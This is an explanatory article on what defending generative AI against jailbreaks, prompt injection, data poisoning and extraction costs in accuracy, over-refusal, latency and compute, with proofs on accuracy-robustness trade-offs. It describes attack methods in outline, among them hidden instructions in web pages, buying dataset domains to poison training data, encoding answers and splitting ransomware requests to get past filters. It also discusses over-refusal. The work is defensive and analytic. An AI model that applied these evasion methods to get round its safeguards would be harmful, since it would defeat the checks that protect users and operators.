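# The costs of defending generative AI against adversarial attacks

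## Attacks, defences and how their costs are measured

Generative AI systems learn patterns from large collections of existing material and use them to produce text, images, code and other content. The best known are large language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chatbots and other products that companies build on them. An adversarial attack is an input, a document or a piece of training data designed to make such a model behave against its developer's or user's wishes. Developers have many defences, from retraining a model to screening its output, but each has drawbacks. A defended system may give more wrong answers, refuse legitimate requests, respond more slowly, use more computing power or lack features that an undefended one would have.

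Language models are open to attack partly because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page or email they have to read as one stream of tokens. Nothing in that stream reliably marks which text has the authority to instruct the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack that enters commands into a database through a field meant for data.

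### Four classes of attack

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, often using role-play, and find others by automated search, sometimes using a second language model to propose and revise prompts. A universal jailbreak is a strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a domain, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it.

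In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. A third party hides instructions in content that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. This is more fully called indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases where users themselves try to override an application's instructions. The danger is greater with agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code interpreter, because a diverted agent can forward private mail or run an attacker's code.

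Poisoning happens before the model is finished. Developers gather training text from the web, and an attacker who controls a little of it can plant examples that change the model's later behaviour, for instance by making it respond harmfully to a trigger phrase. Publishers often distribute a large dataset as a list of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

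Extraction attacks recover text that a model memorised in training, such as personal details or copyrighted articles. Attackers can extract more from larger models, and those who already know part of a text can extract more of the rest. Researchers have recovered fragments of New York Times articles by giving a model a single sentence to continue.

### Where a defence can act

The earliest place to defend a model is its training data. Developers can remove private or dangerous text so that the model never learns it, and check downloads against published cryptographic hashes to catch pages that someone has swapped. The usual drawback is that the model misses useful knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues warn that sanitising the data may make a model worse at generalising and at recognising harmful content.

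Other defences change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests, train it on examples of attacks, or try to make it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge afterwards. These methods take computing power, reduce accuracy on ordinary tasks and lead to over-refusal, in which the model refuses legitimate requests, often ones that resemble harmful ones.

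A lighter intervention is to change the prompt rather than the weights. Developers add safety reminders, or markers that separate their own instructions from the user's words and from outside content. These additions use tokens on every request. Some defences paraphrase the user's input before the model sees it, which can lose what the user meant.

Filters screen a model's inputs or outputs. Many are guard models, separate models that block text they classify as harmful. A guard model adds a second computation to each request, and all kinds of filter produce false positives, legitimate text flagged as an attack. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a critical survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), explains that a filter's position affects the delay. An input filter can save computation because a blocked prompt never reaches the main model, while an output filter has to wait for the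 answer. Other detectors read the model's internal activations. The simplest of these, linear probes, add very little computation, but they need access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model do not have. Attackers can target filters too, and Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that model-based detection cannot stop every impermissible output.

Some designers therefore assume that the model will eventually obey an attacker, and design the surrounding system to limit the damage. They divide work among models with different permissions, or let a model access outside data only through narrow interfaces. These restrictions mainly reduce the features a system can offer. An assistant that cannot send email while it reads a stranger's web page is safer, but it can no longer do some tasks.

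Access rules govern who may use the model and how. Providers verify identities, ban abusers, cap the number of queries and withhold technical outputs such as the probability of each token. These rules also hinder honest users, including researchers who want those probabilities.

### What counts as a successful attack

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of both jailbreaks and defences, write it as

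$$\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts and $S_k$ is 1 if a judge rules that attempt $k$ succeeded and 0 if not. The formula leaves open what counts as an attempt and who the judge is, and both choices can swing the result enormously.

Many benchmarks count goals instead of single attempts. The attacker gets up to $K$ tries at each forbidden request, and one success is enough. If every try succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

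$$P(\text{success within } K \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, even though the attack itself has not improved. In their main benchmark, none of 50 plainly worded harmful requests succeeded against Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta. When they sampled 100 answers to each request at a common default setting for randomness, half of the requests counted as successes under a strict judge, and all of them under a lax one.

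The lax judge looked for stock phrases of refusal and counted any answer without them as a success. The strict judge was another language model, which graded how specific and convincing each answer was. For an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, the success rate was 96.0% under the lax judge and 2.7% under the strict one. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from one of their models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The study is small (50 requests, three modest models) and nobody checked its judges against human labels, so it cannot establish which attacks are strongest. But it does show that a success rate means little unless the judge and the number of tries are reported with it.

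### Formulas for benefit and cost

Researchers usually express the benefit of a defence as the relative reduction in attack success:

$$\nu = \frac{\alpha-\alpha_d}{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attack success rate without the defence and $\alpha_d$ the rate with it. A value of 0 means the defence had no effect, and 1 means no attack in the test succeeded. The ratio doesn't show how much risk is left. A defence that cuts attack success from 60% to 6% scores 0.9, and so does one that cuts it from 1% to 0.1%. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need about a dozen for an even chance of success against the first system and about 700 against the second.

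A model that never answers anything would score a perfect 1. Xu and colleagues make nearly this point about defences whose output looks safe and contains nothing useful. Evaluators therefore also need the change in utility, meaning performance on a set $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary tasks with no attack present:

$$\Delta U = U^{\text{defended}}(\mathcal{D}) - U^{\text{undefended}}(\mathcal{D})$$

If a model answers 80% of test questions correctly before the defence and 77% after it, $\Delta U$ is −3 percentage points. Accuracy tests seldom contain requests that sound dangerous, so they can miss over-refusal, which has its own measure:

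$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{legitimate requests refused}}{\text{all legitimate requests}}$$

For a filter, the same fraction with "flagged" in place of "refused" is the false positive rate.

Even when a filter has a low false positive rate, an agent can fail many tasks. Suppose a filter checks each of the 20 steps in a task and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless steps at random. About 18% of harmless tasks would be blocked at least once. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes the share of safe instructions that a filter wrongly intercepts from the share of safe tasks that the agent completes.

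Overhead is the extra resources a defence consumes. Xu and colleagues define it as three differences between the defended and the undefended system, in tokens, time and memory:

$$\Delta T_{\text{token}} = T_{\text{token}}^{\text{defended}} - T_{\text{token}}^{\text{undefended}}$$

$$\Delta T_{\text{time}} = T_{\text{time}}^{\text{defended}} - T_{\text{time}}^{\text{undefended}}$$

$$\Delta M = M^{\text{defended}} - M^{\text{undefended}}$$

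Wang and colleagues measure peak memory use, which determines whether the system fits on a given graphics processor. Some evaluations report time as a ratio instead of an added amount, dividing the defended system's time by the undefended system's. The two forms can give very different impressions, because one added second triples the wait for a half-second reply but barely lengthens a ten-minute agent task.

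### Costs paid once and costs paid on every request

Defences also differ in when they add overhead. Of the 20 published defences that Xu and colleagues classify, seven add it during training, ten add a single extra pass when a request arrives, and three need several rounds of computation for each request. SmoothLLM, one of these three, runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results.

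If training a defence costs $C$, the model serves $n$ requests in its lifetime, and the defence adds a running cost $c$ to each request, the average cost per request is

$$\frac{C}{n}+c$$

Spending an extra million dollars on training adds a dollar per request if the model serves a million requests, but only a hundredth of a cent if it serves ten billion. Large providers therefore have good reason to prefer defences trained into the model's weights. The computing cost is paid once per model, however, so each new model incurs it again. And if safety training makes a model less accurate or quicker to refuse, the loss affects users on every request for as long as the model is in service.

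### Trade-offs and the Pareto front

Accuracy describes how well a system performs on average inputs, and robustness how well it performs on the worst input an attacker can find. According to Vassilev and colleagues, systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to perform poorly under attack, while those optimised for robustness may be less accurate and less fair. They write that it may be impossible to maximise accuracy, robustness and fairness together, and recommend thinking about the trade-off in terms of multi-objective optimisation.

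Systems can be compared on a chart with accuracy on one axis and robustness on the other. A system is Pareto inefficient if another does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. The remaining systems make up the Pareto front. Of three hypothetical filters, A stops 90% of attacks and refuses 1% of legitimate requests, B stops 95% and refuses 3%, and C stops 88% and refuses 2%. There is no reason to choose C, because A is better on both measures. The choice between A and B depends on how much harm a missed attack does and how much a refusal annoys or harms a customer.

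According to NIST, a new defence that does better than an old one on one axis and worse on the other cannot be called an improvement. NIST wants researchers to measure every attribute together and compare defences on such a plot, though it concedes that this makes evaluation more expensive and comparison harder. The robustness axis is the less trustworthy of the two because it records performance only against the attacks someone thought to try. New defences that look powerful often turn out weak against attacks their designers did not foresee.

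Choosing a filter in practice involves more than two measures. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filtering systems on detection, false positives, delay and price. It gives the example of one filter that detects 95% of harmful content at a dollar a call with a three-second delay, and another that detects 90% at a tenth of a cent a call with a delay of a tenth of a second. The two would rank close together on accuracy, but few businesses could use them interchangeably. The systems with the best measured trade-offs also differed by task. Specialised guard models matched the best general-purpose models at spotting harmful content and ran about five times faster, but the general-purpose models had higher median detection rates on three of four jailbreak datasets.

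### When attacks are rare

A false positive rate of 1% sounds small. Its effect depends on how many of the incoming requests are attacks. Let $\pi$ be that share, $t$ the share of attacks that the filter catches and $f$ its false positive rate. Then

$$\text{share of refusals that hit a real attack} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

If a service receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 10,000 is an attack, it receives 1,000 attacks and 9,999,000 legitimate requests. A filter that catches 95% of attacks stops 950 of them and misses 50, whatever its false positive rate.

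| False positive rate | Legitimate requests refused per day | Attacks stopped per day | Share of refusals that hit an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 950 | about 1% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 950 | about 16% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 950 | about 49% |

If a filter wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests, a person who sends 20 a day meets a wrongful refusal about every five days. At 0.05%, that falls to about once in 100 days. According to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), such refusals interrupt work, reduce trust in the safeguard and add operating costs. The table makes the lower rates look better than they are because it holds the share of attacks caught at 95%. A given filter normally catches fewer attacks when engineers make it flag less.

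The true share of attacks varies by service and is hard to know, but it looks low on the open web. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. This is only a rough guide to how often an agent will encounter an injection, because the search could miss unfamiliar wordings and agents do not visit pages at random. Fewer than half of the 27,860 phrase matches were real injections, and the rest included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Most naive detections in Google's own scan of the web were also harmless, but Google found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

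A filter's false positive rate can also change when the traffic does. Engineers typically run a detector on a sample of harmless prompts and set its threshold so that it flags, say, 5% of them. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on a curated set of instructions, then tested the detectors on prompts from real users. One detector set to flag 5% of the curated instructions flagged roughly 12% to 27% of the harmless real prompts, depending on the language model it was monitoring. Setting the threshold on real prompts controlled false positives better, but it also exposed families of attack that the detectors often missed.

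Very low false positive rates are hard even to measure. The input-moderation test in *BELLS-O* contains 300 harmless prompts. A filter that flags none of them could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, have an actual false positive rate of about 1%, which would mean 100,000 wrongful refusals a day in the example above. To show that a filter's rate is below 0.05%, a tester needs about 6,000 harmless prompts from the traffic the filter will face, and the filter must flag none of them.

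## Proofs about accuracy and robustness

A Pareto front plotted from existing systems doesn't show whether the trade-off is permanent. Better training might push the whole front outwards, or there might be a limit that no training can pass. Researchers first made this question precise for image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list.

An attack on an image classifier is usually a change too small for a person to notice. The attacker may alter every pixel value, but each by no more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly no matter which permitted change the attacker makes, so it cannot exceed standard accuracy.

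The best-known defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for the change $\delta$ that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\right]$$

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when training images were scarce, mainly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With more data the benefit shrank and then became a loss, contrary to a popular view that adversarial training would improve standard accuracy because altered images are extra training data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network scored 92.2% on unaltered images and 0% under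 attack (with $\varepsilon$ at 8/255 of the pixel range). Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 41.9% but cut standard accuracy to 79.6%. When the attacker could change each pixel by only a quarter as much, the loss of standard accuracy was under three points.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy* (2018) reported a similar pattern in 18 models not trained to resist attack, where the more accurate models were generally easier to fool. The models differed in many other ways, so the comparison could not show that accuracy was the cause.

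### A task in which the two goals conflict

To find out whether the training method was to blame, Tsipras and colleagues invented a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees $d+1$ numbers, or features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

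The feature $x_1$ has the right sign with probability $p$, say 95%, and an attacker limited to small changes cannot reverse it. Each of the other features is almost pure noise, with a mean shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the right answer. Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features and $\eta$ is 0.03. Each has the right sign only about 51% of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of just 0.01. The expected value of that average is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier has to use the weak features to exceed 95% accuracy.

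An attacker who can shift each number by $2\eta$, here 0.06, can move the mean of every weak feature from $+\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. Their average then points to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, against this attacker, any classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$ the multiplier is 19, which gives these limits:

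| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The proof compares two situations that look the same to the classifier. In the first, the label is +1, $x_1$ is correctly positive, and an attacker has made the weak features point to −1. In the second, there is no attack, the label is −1, and $x_1$ is wrongly positive. Because the classifier can't distinguish them, it is right in the first situation only as often as it is wrong in the second. The first situation makes up 95% of attacked inputs, and the second makes up 5% of ordinary ones. The classifier's robust accuracy can therefore be at most 19 times its error rate on ordinary inputs.

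More data cannot help, because the task itself creates the conflict. But the loss here is small. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ gives up just four points of standard accuracy and reaches 95% on both measures. The size of the loss depends on how accurate the best tamper-proof feature is. If $x_1$ were right 99.9% of the time, a classifier could score 99.9% on both.

Tsipras and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in real images, which have no feature labelled as tamper-proof. They used a simple classifier that told handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the answer, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier.

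### Natural error and boundary error

An input can fail under attack because the classifier already gets it wrong, or because the classifier gets it right but the input lies within reach of the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

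where natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs that are wrong without an attack and boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ the share that are right but within reach. The equation holds for every classifier, so it does not prove that reducing one term must increase the other.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" gives a toy example in which the more accurate classifier is less robust. The example divides a line into strips of width $\varepsilon$ whose correct labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

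Zhang and colleagues turned the decomposition into a training method called TRADES, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left\{\phi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{X'}\ \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\right\}$$

Here $f(X)$ is the model's score for an input $X$, the sign of that score is the predicted label, and $X'$ is an altered version of $X$ that the attacker could produce. The penalty $\phi$ is larger when the number inside it is negative, so the first term penalises wrong answers on ordinary inputs and the second penalises answers that change under attack. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In the example with the strips, a very large $\lambda$ leads to the accurate but fragile classifier, and a very small $\lambda$ leads to the one that always gives the same answer.

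On CIFAR-10, the method produced a gradual trade-off:

| Weight on consistency ($1/\lambda$) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Gaining the first 18 points of robust accuracy lowered standard accuracy by about four points, and gaining the next six lowered it by more than five. On MNIST, the same range of weights lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point, perhaps because the task is easier. These results cover one method and one small network per dataset, so they show the trade-off under TRADES, not under the best possible method. Zhang and colleagues also note that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, though later algorithms reduced that time.

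### Why robust learning can need more data

A task may allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust and still make such a classifier hard to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes of points that form bell-shaped clouds around opposite centres in $d$ dimensions. They set the noise so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% standard error. For robust learning, the number of examples $n$ must satisfy

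$$\frac{c}{\log d}\ \le\ \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}\ \le\ c'$$

with $c$ and $c'$ constants. For a fixed $\varepsilon$ that is not too small, the requirement grows roughly as the square root of the number of dimensions, so 100 times as many dimensions call for about ten times as many examples. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm.

A classifier learned from one example has a noisy weight on every feature. On ordinary inputs, the errors in these weights mostly cancel out, but an attacker can make them add up by matching the direction of each change to the sign of the feature's weight. More examples average out the noise and leave the attacker less to exploit. With enough examples, a classifier in this model can have at most 1% error even under attack. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues built, however, accuracy and robustness conflict even with unlimited data.

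The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues show that when every feature is either +1 or −1, linear classifiers still need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each altered feature back to the nearer value, a simple non-linear step, removes the need. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding such a step gave almost the best robustness then known against moderate attacks. Good results on MNIST were therefore weak evidence that a defence would work elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted its training images even under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on new ones.

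### The case that images allow both

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. One of them, Hongyang Zhang, was also the lead author of TRADES. Their argument rests on how far apart the classes are. They call a task $r$-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and they measured the distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value:

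| Image collection | Usual limit on the attacker's change | Smallest distance between classes in training data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In each collection, the gap between classes is more than twice the change that experimenters usually allow.

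Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for a separated task. This classifier measures how far an image is from the set of all possible images in each class and picks the nearest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. After a change of less than $r$, the image is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

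This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because the two make opposite assumptions. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the classes overlap, since the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features follow bell curves, which extend without limit. Their attacker can also erase the entire difference between the two classes' average weak features. Yang and colleagues reply that standard image collections have no such overlap and that the usual attacks are much smaller than the gap between classes.

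Yang and colleagues have the better evidence for curated photographs and very small changes. Their assumption is less secure for other data and larger changes. They measured distances in finite samples, and a larger sample could contain closer pairs. The guarantee also no longer holds once the attacker's change exceeds half the gap. On SVHN, half the gap is only about one and a half times the usual limit on the attacker's change. Yang and colleagues warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security, and that small pixel changes are only a small part of the possible attacks.

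Knowing that an accurate and robust classifier exists is also not enough to train one, since no one has every possible image of a cat. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained with the three most robust methods they tested performed much better on training images than on new ones. They then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. On SVHN, this raised the standard accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85.2%, but robust accuracy fell from 43.5% to 43.1%. Part of the accuracy loss evidently comes from how people train networks, but even with dropout, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary ones.

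Tsipras and colleagues had already written that, even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, current models may get their accuracy from fragile features and lose some of it when training removes those features. Both sides therefore expect the methods of their day to reduce accuracy, but they disagree about whether a better method could avoid this. According to Vassilev and colleagues, NIST still described fully characterising such trade-offs as an open research problem in 2025.

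### What changes with text

To apply the separation argument to text, one must first choose a measure of distance under which requests that deserve different treatment are far apart and disguised versions of the same request are close together. Unlike pixels, which can be changed slightly, tokens can only be replaced, added or deleted whole, and the number of these edits is a poor guide to the change in meaning. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a harmful request may differ from a harmless one by a single word. Yet a complete paraphrase can preserve a sentence's meaning, and a jailbreak can add hundreds of tokens to a request without changing what it asks for.

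Researchers have not agreed on how to measure distance between texts, or on how large a change to allow. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that measured robustness depends heavily on both choices, and that robustness to small changes may not hold for larger ones. The convention of allowing only a tiny change $\varepsilon$ to an image let researchers compare results, but an attacker using text can write anything that fits in the prompt.

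The definition of a correct output also changes. An image has one right label, which a small alteration should not affect, but a question has many acceptable answers, and a good answer should often change when the question does. Consistency alone is therefore a poor goal, since a chatbot can achieve it by refusing every request.

The mechanism behind the bound of Tsipras and colleagues could still apply. If a user says that she is a nurse asking about an overdose, her claim is evidence about which answer would help, but anyone can type the same words. A model that ignores such claims is harder to deceive and less helpful to nurses. The formula cannot be used to calculate how much less helpful, because nobody knows the equivalent of $p$ for a conversation.

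### Theory about transformers and language models

Recent proofs deal with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but usually in simplified form. One common setting is in-context learning, in which a model infers how to handle a new case from solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) analysed transformers with a linear form of attention. Each prompt contains labelled numerical points from two bell-shaped clouds, followed by an unlabelled point that an attacker may have moved. With enough layers and examples, an adversarially trained transformer can approach the lowest robust error possible for any classifier, even on tasks of this type that were not in its training. A transformer with ordinary training cannot do this, even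 with unlimited data.

Robustness still has a price in this setting. If $\mu$ is the vector of average feature values for one class and $\Sigma$ describes their noise, the best weights for unaltered points and for attacked points are

$$w_{\text{standard}}=\Sigma^{-1}\mu\qquad\qquad w_{\text{robust}}=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tau$ increases with the attacker's reach. The standard weights rely heavily on features with little noise, even if the classes differ only slightly on them. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another, independent of it, has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The standard weights, 1 and 40, give 98.7% accuracy, but an attacker who can move a point by a distance of 0.51 reduces that to practically zero. The best weights against this attacker are about 0.5 and 0.1. They give 69% accuracy under attack and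 only 85% without one. If all features were independent and equally noisy, the two formulas would give the same classifier and the trade-off would disappear. Kumano also proves that robust prediction needs more examples in the prompt, much as Schmidt and colleagues found for training data.

Other work on in-context learning is more encouraging. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) reported a "minimal" trade-off when small transformers learned to fit straight-line relationships from prompts that an attacker had partly altered. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) derived a robustness limit that grows with a model's capacity and compared it with results from 21 pretrained language models. The test measured the share of example labels in a prompt that an experimenter could flip before accuracy fell below 70%. Among models that passed 70%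 on unaltered prompts, those with more capacity tended to withstand more flipped labels. A trade-off is still possible, because a larger model may improve on both measures and still lose accuracy if its developer trains it to resist attack. The test also used flipped labels, which are very different from jailbreaks.

Theorists connect small continuous changes to attacks made of tokens through embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its tokens. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves for a linear transformer that training against larger changes to the embeddings tightens a bound on the model's error when an attacker alters the original inputs. This helps explain why developers can train on altered embeddings, which take much less computation to find than jailbreaks. The training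 objective for language models still includes a separate term to preserve performance on ordinary tasks, and the theorem does not establish how much of that performance remains.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) defines "refusal-escape directions" as small changes to the embeddings of a harmful request that move the model from refusing towards answering, without changing how it internally represents the request's harmful meaning. To remove every such direction, the model's attention and feed-forward layers must together compute one particular function throughout a region of harmful inputs. The proof assumes that the functions involved are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Two real-analytic functions that agree throughout an open region must agree everywhere on the connected space around it. Removing the directions therefore also determines what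 the layers compute on nearby harmless inputs. If good answers to those inputs require a different function, no setting of the weights can both remove every direction and produce good answers. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a related conflict exists for programs that rewrite prompts before the model receives them.

The theorem of Chen and colleagues applies to language models more directly than the work on image labels or linear transformers, but it depends heavily on the requirement that every escape direction be removed. A smooth function can follow one rule almost exactly in one region and a different rule almost exactly in another, as a steep S-shaped curve does on either side of its bend, so a developer who removed nearly all of the escape directions would not run into the contradiction. Hosted chatbots also limit users to real tokens, which reach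 a tiny fraction of the possible embeddings. In experiments on five open-weight models, Chen and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks moved largely along the estimated escape directions, but they did not measure how much utility a model would lose if training weakened those directions.

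## Proofs that filters and safety training cannot be complete

Theorists have proved limits on safety training, filters that classify text by its meaning, detectors of altered images, and filters that use much less compute than the model they guard. Each proof rests on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

### Rare behaviours and long prompts

Safety training usually makes harmful answers rarer without removing the model's ability to produce them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain conditions a prompt can bring such behaviour back. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

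$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_-$ produces badly behaved text, $\mathbb{P}_+$ produces well-behaved text, and $\alpha$ is the initial weight of the bad component. When the model receives a prompt $s$, the balance shifts towards whichever component was more likely to have produced that prompt:

$$\text{odds of the bad component}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

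Wolf and colleagues assume that the two components stay distinguishable however long the prompt becomes. If the attacker samples a prompt from $\mathbb{P}_-$, each sentence adds at least $\beta$, on average, to the logarithm of the odds. The odds therefore grow exponentially with length, and some prompt of about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

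sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour to within $\varepsilon$ of the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to +1. Suppose $\beta$ is 10, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is two in a billion. Three sentences are enough. If further training made the bad component half a billion times rarer, five would be enough.

Some developers generate several answers and show the user only the best-behaved one. Generating $n$ answers adds $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences to the attack length in the formula. In the example, generating 100 answers multiplies the cost of each reply by about 100 and lengthens the guaranteed attack by half a sentence.

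No one can extract the two components from a real model. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used its text to prompt the original. The original's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, and a standard safety prompt delayed this by about one more sentence. They also estimated that $\beta$ was five times larger in the chat model than in the version without safety training. They therefore conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

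The theorem requires that the bad component stay bad after every prompt and remain distinguishable from the good one. People often omit these conditions when they summarise the theorem as "any behaviour with non-zero probability can be triggered". A model that produced a harmful sentence only through a rare random slip might meet neither condition. The experiments tested attitudes (agreeableness and views on immigration), which are easier to draw out than a correct answer to a difficult technical question. If a developer removed a behaviour completely, $\alpha$ would be zero and the formula would give no finite length.

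### Codes and harmless-looking parts

Developers add filters partly because safety training is unreliable. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that filters which judge meaning also have limits. They begin with Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. No filter can therefore recognise all malicious code. They concede that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, although virus detection is hard in practice too.

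The main proof covers texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can put its answer into any reversible code a user specifies, and that the filter receives only the coded answer. Suppose the filter allows text A and forbids text B. Some reversible code turns B into A, so a filter that receives A cannot distinguish an ordinary answer from a coded version of B. To block every coded version of B, the filter must also block A. The same reasoning applies to every text, so the filter must either allow everything or block everything.

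This argument depends mainly on its strict requirement. A filter that blocked only text likely to be in code would still stop many attacks, though it would inconvenience people who work with encoded data. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover filters that examine the request and the answer together. In their extreme case, a filter allows only two answers, and an attacker uses them to extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 requests, so even a simple limit on requests would be a serious obstacle.

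Instead of using codes, an attacker can ask for harmless-looking parts of something harmful. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, but many of its functions have ordinary uses. Someone could request these functions in separate conversations and combine them. A filter that judges each conversation alone can stop this only by refusing requests that honest programmers also make. But the attacker must already know how the parts fit together, which limits how much the model contributes.

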